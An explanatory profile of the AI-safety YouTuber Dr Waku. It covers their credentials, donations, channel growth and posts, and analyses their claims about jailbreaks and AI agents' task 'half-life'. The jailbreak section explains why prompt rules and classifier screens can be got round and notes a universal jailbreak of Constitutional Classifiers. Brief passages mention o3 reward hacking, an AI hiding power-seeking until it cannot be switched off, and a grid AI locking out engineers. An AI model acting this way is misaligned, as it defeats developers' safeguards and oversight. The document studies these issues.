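# Dr Waku: self-described background and the start of the YouTube channel

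## What Dr Waku says about their training and involvement in AI safety

Dr Waku is the online name of a YouTuber who talks about artificial intelligence to a general audience. The channel began in April 2023 and includes interviews and explainer videos. Much of it concerns AI safety, the work of preventing harm from AI systems, from everyday failures to catastrophe.

In a March 2025 post on the social network Bluesky, Dr Waku (2025) complained that "AI safety" has several confusing meanings and sorted them by where any malicious goals come from. Robustness concerns systems that might fail even though nobody has malicious goals. In misuse, the malicious goals come from a human, and in existential risk they come from the AI.

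This scheme is handy for beginners, but its last category doesn't match the usual meaning of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. That definition depends on how bad the outcome is, not on who wanted it. Using AI to build a civilisation-ending weapon would count as misuse for Dr Waku, but most other people in the field would call it an existential risk. Many researchers also worry about an AI that destroys a great deal while pursuing a goal unrelated to people, and it would be odd to call such an AI "malicious".

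### The biography and the doctorate

Dr Waku's Bluesky biography begins "YouTuber, AI research scientist, computer science PhD", and then adds a sentence about how AI will affect everyone. Anyone can check the first item by opening the channel, but the other two rest on Dr Waku's word. A doctorate is normally easy to verify because universities catalogue dissertations by author, but "Dr Waku" is a handle and can't be looked up that way. People with the job title "AI research scientist" work on speech recognition, robotics and many other things, so the title doesn't by itself mean that Dr Waku does research on AI safety.

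AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, also describes Dr Waku as a computer science PhD and AI research scientist in its *Media channels* list, last updated on 11 March 2026. The entry says that they talk about how AI will likely "affect all of us and society as a whole", which is almost identical to the Bluesky biography apart from the word "likely". Whoever wrote the entry probably copied Dr Waku's own description, from Bluesky or from somewhere else Dr Waku had used it, so the entry adds very little to the case for the degree.

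The entry is better evidence that AISafety.com's editors think Dr Waku's videos are worth a newcomer's time, an outside judgement that doesn't depend on anyone's credentials. They put the channel on the same list as Robert Miles AI Safety, which they call the most popular educational channel on the subject, and the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

A reader could easily assume that Dr Waku's doctorate is in computer security. The podcast description for Mindblowers' *Will AI bring us a world of abundance or Cyberpunk?* calls Dr Waku "a leading authority in AI development and cybersecurity", and Dr Waku often posts about the subject on Bluesky. In December 2024 they publicised a forum on AI security in Paris for about 150 experts and invited interested followers to get in touch. In March 2025 they wrote about an institution that had asked people not to bring devices with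 DeepSeek (a Chinese AI company's app) to a meeting. They attributed the request to fear of data leaking to China.

All of this points to an interest in security, but it doesn't establish the field of Dr Waku's degree. Many people with a doctorate in one part of computer science work in another, and podcast descriptions are written to attract listeners and tell them what a guest can discuss, not to report the subject of a dissertation. Dr Waku's own biography gives the field only as "computer science", and no more specific statement under the handle has turned up, so a doctorate in security is possible but for now a guess.

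### AI security and the argument about jailbreaks

*Intro to AI Security with Dr Waku*, a July 2025 episode of ControlAI's podcast, shows Dr Waku's interest in security. ControlAI campaigns for humanity to stay in control of AI, and Max Winga hosts its podcast. The 51-minute episode was the third, after one with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy on avoiding extinction and one with the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler (ControlAI, 2025).

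Winga introduces Dr Waku as an AI research scientist and YouTuber. Their conversation is mostly about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. They discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and how developers' training methods leave LLMs inherently vulnerable. They also discuss the growing threat from well-funded, highly focused bad actors who can already use current models. These are all problems of misuse in Dr Waku's three-way scheme.

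In a post of a few sentences on 19 March 2025, Dr Waku argued that it is probably impossible to defend an LLM fully against jailbreaks.

An LLM that powers a product usually receives instructions from both the developer and the user. The developer writes standing rules, such as that the model should only discuss the company's products, and the user then types a request. Both go into the same prompt, and the model bases its reply on all of the text. Dr Waku says, "All instructions within the prompt exist at the same level."

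In an ordinary computer, a privileged part of the system checks permissions and refuses programs that lack them, whatever the wording of the request. An LLM has no such checkpoint, so when the two sets of instructions conflict, it has to work out from the text which should take precedence. Dr Waku claims that this confusion over precedence "cannot be fully resolved" and concludes that there is no way to enforce rules.

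Dr Waku's argument depends on an unstated step. When a model has to judge precedence for itself, the user writes part of the text on which the judgement depends, and can keep rewriting it until the model gets it wrong. The model could still judge correctly every time, but the defender has to ensure this for every possible wording, since an attacker needs only one that works.

The premise that all instructions sit at the same level is true of the format but not quite true of the model's behaviour. Developers mark in the prompt where their own rules end and the user's message begins, and they can train a model on many examples of conflict in which their rules take priority. A model trained this way does rank its instructions, and it usually follows the developer's. Dr Waku could fairly answer that "usually" is not enough. The ranking is learned, and it is not guaranteed to hold for wordings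 unlike those in the training examples. This training therefore weakens the premise but leaves the conclusion, which is qualified by "fully", mostly intact.

Layered defences are a more serious challenge, at least to the claim that rules can't be enforced. A developer can have a second model screen each request before the main model sees it, and a third screen the reply before the user does. If either screen flags the text, ordinary software blocks it, whatever the precedence of instructions in the main model's prompt. This is enforcement in the plain sense of the word. But each screen is itself a learned system that can misjudge what it reads. An attacker has to fool several models with the same attempt, which is harder, and often much harder, but nobody can show that it is impossible.

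Dr Waku had written about a defence of this type the day before. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built a system called Constitutional Classifiers that screens a model's inputs and outputs. By Dr Waku's account, Anthropic reported that 3,000 hours of attempts had failed to break it. The company then opened a public contest, and within weeks someone had built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests.

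This supports the view that complete protection is out of reach. It also suggests that hours of failed attempts are a poor measure of security, since the next person may have an idea that the previous ones didn't. Still, a defence that holds for 3,000 hours will stop nearly all casual users. It may not stop the well-funded, focused groups mentioned in the ControlAI episode, which have the money to keep trying, so the difference between a strong defence and a complete one matters a lot in their case.

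The argument also has a gap that works in Dr Waku's favour, because many of the rules that jailbreaks target aren't in the prompt. A model that refuses to help with a weapon will typically do so even without instructions from the developer, because it learned to refuse during training. There are then no competing instructions to rank, and a jailbreak works by getting around the training. Even a perfect solution to the precedence problem would leave jailbreaks possible. The ControlAI episode, which emphasises vulnerabilities that come from training, seems closer to the root of the problem than the Bluesky post.

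### Donations and the advisor call

Besides talking about AI safety, Dr Waku has contributed to it, though the record here consists mainly of small donations. They have a profile on Manifund, a website where people propose projects, many of them in AI safety, and others fund them. In April 2026 the profile listed five donations totaling $420. Manifund gives only rough ages for them (such as "about 1 year ago"), so the dates below are estimates.

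| Recipient | Amount | Age shown in April 2026 | Probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 10th edition | $250 | about 2 years | early 2024 |
| 80,000 Hours | $10 | over 1 year | autumn 2024 |
| Video explainers and podcasts on AI alignment | $10 | over 1 year | autumn 2024 |
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | $50 | about 1 year | early 2025 |
| AI Governance Exchange | $100 | about 1 year | early 2025 |

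In *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, Trazzi proposed to publish one video a week for a year on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). In late November 2026, Manifund listed Dr Waku's friendly comment on the project as about two years old, which fits autumn 2024. Dr Waku probably gave to 80,000 Hours at the same time, because a single $20 deposit paid for that gift and the one to the explainers. The later camp donation is unlikely to be much older than 23 December 2024, when Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) announced the appeal in *Funding Case*.

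Most of the money went to AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join a team and try out a concrete research or policy project, often alongside a degree or a day job. Dr Waku's largest gift was $250 for the camp's tenth edition. In its appeal for that edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that it was out of funding and that their money would decide whether the edition went ahead. It did go ahead, and Ellen later wrote in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that $65,500 had been raised for it on Manifund.

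Dr Waku donated to the camp but probably didn't take part in it. Several former participants left comments on its two fundraising pages about what it had done for their careers, but Dr Waku's profile shows no comment on either page.

When Dr Waku donated to 80,000 Hours, they added that they had "benefited greatly" from a call with one of its advisors. 80,000 Hours helps people move into careers that tackle what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and it now puts most of its effort into AI. Dr Waku's comment probably dates from autumn 2024, like the gift, but they didn't say when the call took place or what came of it.

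On 20 November 2024, Dr Waku announced their own Manifund fundraiser to cover the channel's costs. Five days later, they wrote on Bluesky to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, hoping to talk about its podcast and asking to join Wiblin's effective altruism "starter pack", a shared list of accounts to follow. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and AI safety draws many of its people from it. Dr Waku seems to have been building closer ties with the organised AI safety community that autumn, when the channel was about a year and a half old.

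It is unclear how Dr Waku first came to AI safety, since no account in their own words has come to light. The donations don't explain it, because the earliest dates from most of a year after the channel began. Of the items here, only the advisor call could predate the channel, and Dr Waku's one sentence about it gives no reason to think it did.

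## The start, growth and format of the YouTube channel

On 5 April 2025, Dr Waku wrote on Bluesky that the channel was two years old that day, which puts its start at about 5 April 2023. They didn't specify whether they were counting from the channel's creation or its first video, which could be months apart. The first video's title and date were not found. The 2023 date is about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when many people were trying to make sense of LLMs for the first time.

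### Subscribers and views

By its second anniversary, the channel had 28,600 subscribers and 1.25 million views, and Dr Waku said it was "fair to say it's changed my life". The only earlier count is in the title they gave the fundraiser of 20 November 2024, "24,000 subscriber YouTube channel on AI safety". No count from 2026 has been found.

Based on a rounded count of 24,000 subscribers at the time of the fundraiser, the channel gained about 1,230 a month in the nineteen and a half months before it and about 1,030 a month in the four and a half months after it, a slowdown of about a sixth. The second rate is sensitive to the rounding because it depends on a difference of only 4,600. If the channel had 23,500 subscribers that day, the rates would be about 1,200 and 1,140. Perfectly steady growth over the two years would have put the count at about 23,300, so growth probably slowed, but perhaps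 not by much.

Even a real slowdown wouldn't mean the channel was in trouble. One popular video can bring in months' worth of subscribers, so a hit in 2023 or 2024 would raise the first average and make ordinary winter growth look slow. Two subscriber counts aren't enough to distinguish this from a gradual decline in growth.

By the anniversary, the channel had gained about one subscriber for every 44 views. This ratio doesn't show how many videos a typical subscriber had watched, because people who never subscribed also account for some of the views, possibly most of them. The view count also leaves out how long people watched, which matters for a channel that tries to explain difficult ideas. Someone who gives up on an interview early can add as much to the count as someone who finishes it.

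### Subjects and format

Dr Waku has described the channel's subject in slightly different ways. In the fundraiser's title, it is a channel "on AI safety". Five days later, introducing themselves to another YouTuber, they wrote that they focus on "how AI will impact society and AI safety". Their Bluesky biography mentions only the effects of AI on people and society.

These descriptions are compatible, and they probably differ because they were written for different audiences. "AI safety" is a natural choice for a title on Manifund. The message to the other YouTuber is probably the best guide to the channel as a whole, since Dr Waku wasn't asking for money and had room to name both subjects.

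It is unclear whether the channel focused on AI safety from the start. All of the dated descriptions come from November 2024 or later. Dr Waku's first gift to AI Safety Camp shows that they cared about the subject within about a year of starting the channel, but it doesn't show what the first videos covered.

The entry in *Media channels* ends with "plus interviews with experts", which suggests that the channel is mainly solo videos, with interviews as an addition. One line in a directory is weak evidence for this, though. No reliable figures were found for the videos' usual length or frequency.

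The same list includes other channels for a newcomer to choose from. Rational Animations makes animated videos, Siliconversations explains AI safety with stick figures, and Species produces mini-documentaries. AI Explained follows new developments, while Doom Debates centres on long arguments about existential risk. The editors mention a visual style or type of programme for each of these, but for Dr Waku they mention the presenter's background and the subject. The Inside View may be the closest match. It also combines explainers with interviews, but its interviews are specifically with AI safety researchers, and it publishes fictional stories and walk-throughs of papers too.

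### The cancelled fundraiser

Dr Waku's Manifund project was meant to "cover anticipated costs for making videos in 2025". Neither the budget nor the amount they sought is on record. The only available part of their case for the channel is the project's title, which begins with the subscriber count.

The subscriber count is a sensible thing to lead with, because a donor who funds a new channel risks that nobody will watch it, and Dr Waku already had an audience. But the channel had reached 24,000 subscribers before the appeal, so a donor would also want to know what the extra money would change. It might pay for more or better videos, or it might just cover costs that Dr Waku would otherwise have paid. Covering those costs could still be worthwhile if the channel would otherwise have to stop, but a donor can't judge from the subscriber count whether that was likely.

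Dr Waku was also competing with other video makers for the same donors. Manifund's list of AI governance projects included appeals from Michel Justen, who wanted to turn a video from an amateur side project into a professional animation, and Gaurav Yadav, who wanted to make videos explaining ideas in AI governance. Both were seeking money for particular pieces of work, while Dr Waku was asking for a year's running costs.

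The project didn't go ahead. Its one-line summary in Manifund's list now begins with the word "CANCELLED" but is otherwise the same as in November 2024. Dr Waku probably added the word, since people who propose projects on Manifund write their own summaries, but gave no reason or date. In April 2026, Dr Waku's Manifund account showed no money coming in apart from their own deposits, so the appeal doesn't seem to have raised anything for the channel through the site.

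In March 2025, a few months after launching the appeal, Dr Waku was still encouraging other people to make videos. They told their Bluesky followers about the Digital Media Accelerator, through which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funds creators who raise awareness of AI. They offered to collaborate with or give tips to anyone who wanted to make "long or short video content", but didn't mention whether they had applied for the money themselves.

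## Posts on X and Bluesky, and the channel's community spaces

Bluesky is the only social network where posts by Dr Waku have been found. It is unclear whether they also post on X under this name, or whether the YouTube channel has paid memberships. A search found no Discord server or Patreon page, but this is weak evidence that neither exists, since people often need an invitation link to find a Discord server.

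On the channel's second anniversary, Dr Waku thanked everyone who "participates in my community" but didn't say where that community meets. The phrase may refer to members of a private server, or just to people who comment under the videos.

### The Bluesky account

Dr Waku probably joined Bluesky around 17 November 2024, the date of the earliest post found. Within days they were introducing themselves and joking that Bluesky needed a "fail whale", the picture Twitter used to show when it was overloaded. The latest post found is from 27 June 2025, and it is unclear whether the account is still active.

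Between those dates Dr Waku wrote 22 posts and made three reposts. Six of the 22 posts are from November and eight are from the second half of March, with nothing between 24 December and 15 March. From mid-April Dr Waku posted only about twice a month, but each of the last five posts opens a thread, which none of the earlier posts does. Two of those threads are ten posts long. Dr Waku seems to have moved from quick remarks towards short written explainers.

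Many of the posts share new research. In April 2025 Dr Waku described PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which an AI replicates AI research papers from scratch, and pointed out that the AI must in effect become "an (AI) research scientist", which is Dr Waku's own job title. They also complained that people keep changing the standards for AI, dismissing early successes as "just search" and then getting used to machines that win at chess and Go.

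On policy, they recommended a newsletter about AI safety in China and a paper on why governments should restrict computing power rather than, say, talent. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), they pointed out that the Canadian AI Safety Institute already used that acronym.

Some of these notes contain mistakes. In April 2025 Dr Waku announced the release of "o4 and o3-mini", but the new OpenAI models were o3 and o4-mini. In March they wrote that about three of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips match an Nvidia H100 and four match a B200. That would make the B200 only a third faster than the H100, but Nvidia rates it at more than twice as fast.

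Dr Waku offered tips to new video makers in March 2025, along with a pointer to the Digital Media Accelerator. This was fairly early, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described the drive to take AI safety to the general public as recent in April 2026. It quoted Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research and had concluded that there was now plenty of research but the field needed people to explain it.

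Tips could well be useful, because explainers take a lot of work. Dr Waku had encouraged Trazzi's plan for 52 videos. Trazzi had published five explainers at that point, with 1,000 to 5,000 views each, and listed underestimating the time per video as a way the plan could fail. It is not known whether anyone accepted Dr Waku's offer.

### Sorting risks by malicious goals

Dr Waku divides AI safety into robustness, misuse and existential risk. If a hospital's model learned from one brand of scanner and misreads images from another, that is a robustness problem, since nobody involved wants a wrong diagnosis. A criminal getting an LLM to write scam emails is misuse. An example of existential risk is an AI that seeks power over people and hides this from its developers until they can no longer switch it off.

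Sorting by the source of the goals is useful because the remedies differ. The hospital should test its model on unfamiliar scanners, the LLM's developer should make it harder for criminals to get help from it, and the developers of the power-seeking AI need a way to find out what its actual goals are.

*Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, a philosophy paper, discusses the worry that an easier way to give AI systems the right goals would also make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to give them harmful ones. In Dr Waku's scheme, the trade-off is that an AI which reliably does what it is told is less likely to have malicious goals of its own, but more useful to a human who has them.

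The same paper lists malicious groups and systems that become uncontrollable as the two main existential threats from AI. *Exploration 5.2*, an Oregon State University course page, also lists misalignment and malicious use as sources of existential risk. Dr Waku could avoid this overlap with misuse by calling the last category "misalignment".

A new label wouldn't help with a catastrophe that involves no malice. For example, a country might let an AI run its power grid and tell it to minimise recorded outages. Engineers sometimes cut the power to make repairs, and each cut counts as an outage, so the AI might lock them out. If a fault then spread, the engineers couldn't intervene, and hospitals could go without power for weeks.

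The AI did not intend harm and no human misused it, so by Dr Waku's test this is a robustness problem, like the misread scans. But robustness researchers try to make systems perform well in unfamiliar conditions, and this AI already performs well at the wrong thing, so a more robust version might have been even better at keeping the engineers out.

In May 2025 Dr Waku told their followers about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the existential risk from superintelligence. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it had other uses for what they are made of, not because it hated them.

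In a milder case, Dr Waku's own feed quoted an April 2025 finding by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, that o3 had made several attempts at "reward hacking", or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Nobody had given o3 a malicious goal, and cheating on a test is hardly malice, but o3 wasn't simply failing at the task either.

*Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AI safety and security, handles such cases better by separating misalignment, where an AI does something it knows its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising. The question about o3 is then whether it knew its developers didn't want it to cheat, and the same question applies to the grid.

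*Risk Areas* has two further categories, misuse and structural risk. In structural risk, several agents together cause harm that is no single agent's fault. For example, trading programs could crash a market because each one sells when the others do. Dr Waku would have to classify that as a robustness problem, even though every program may have worked as designed.

The four-part version requires someone to establish what an AI knew, which is often difficult. Dr Waku's version is easier to remember, and a small change would fix most of its problems. If the last category covered goals the developers never intended, rather than malicious ones, it would include Yudkowsky's superintelligence and probably the power grid.

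### The half-life of AI agents

On 27 June 2025, Dr Waku began a thread by saying that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, "have a half-life for their success rates". Dr Waku compared this to radioactive decay, with a constant chance of failure in each period. The wording closely follows the title of a paper from the month before, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), but Ord phrased the idea as a question and called the evidence "merely suggestive".

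Ord was reanalysing METR's data. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and works out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure is constant, this length is the agent's half-life. Write t for the length of a task and h for the half-life. The chance of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6.25% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks under a minute.

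Both t and h are measured in human working time. In the opening post, Dr Waku writes only "each time period", which a reader could take to mean clock time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might spend only a few minutes on a "one-hour" task.

The risk of failure would be constant if a task were a long chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of going wrong, and if a single failure ruined the whole attempt. Constant risk implies that agents rarely recover from mistakes. It also implies that an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

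METR's original results, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), already suggested a problem with this. If risk is constant, an agent's 50% length should be about 3.1 times its 80% length, but the measured factor was four to six. Real success rates seem to fall more gradually than the formula predicts.

For humans the mismatch is much larger, and Ord understated it. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant risk would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the figure should be about 0.4%.

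#### Measurements from 2026

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), to METR's data. When k is 1, this is Dr Waku's half-life. The risk falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

This changed Ord's mind. In February, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant half-life, and put k at about 0.6. With that value and h still at one hour, success is 35% at two hours instead of 25%, and 20% at four hours instead of 6.25%. But the agent is less reliable on short tasks, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time drops from 19 minutes to about 9.

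The new curve describes the results better than a constant half-life, but this doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce a similar pattern even if the risk were constant within every task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half had a half-life of four hours, overall success would be 45% at one hour, 36% at two hours and 25% at four. A single half-life that gave 45% at one hour would give 20% at two hours and 4% at four. The decline is more gradual with the mix only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025 but didn't return to it in February.

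Tasks differ a lot in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If these tasks were all equally risky per minute, GPT-5 would have roughly a 50% chance of succeeding at each. With METR's usual six attempts per task, only a few percent of tasks should have had the same result every time.

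Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a way to use such repeated attempts to test whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the agent should succeed at both attempts as often as it succeeds at two-hour tasks. If the risk falls during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than a fresh start, so the agent should succeed at both short attempts less often than at a two-hour task. If the risk rises, it should succeed at both more often.

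Zhao found no model in METR's data with clear evidence of falling risk. In the older of METR's two datasets, the evidence pointed to rising risk for the five strongest models. In the newer one, it pointed to rising risk for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If longer tasks are instead harder for an agent from the start, the results would look like rising risk even if mistakes didn't build up. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

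*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to this, with generated tasks of adjustable length and 10,664 attempts by AI agents. A constant risk per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. This is the best support for Dr Waku's 2026 post, but the only alternatives tested were a straight line and a sudden threshold, not a gradually falling risk. METR's long tasks are also less repetitive, and more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

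Using human time at all raises a further problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. For an agent with a 10-minute half-life, constant risk predicts that the success rate falls from 87% to 12.5% over that range. No single half-life can fit both this flat stretch and the steeper decline after it.

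Even where the half-life formula holds, its predictions are only as accurate as the estimate of h, which has become very rough for the best models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For a task that takes a person 24 hours, the formula gives a 25% chance of success with the 12-hour estimate, 4% with the low end of the interval and 78% with the high end.
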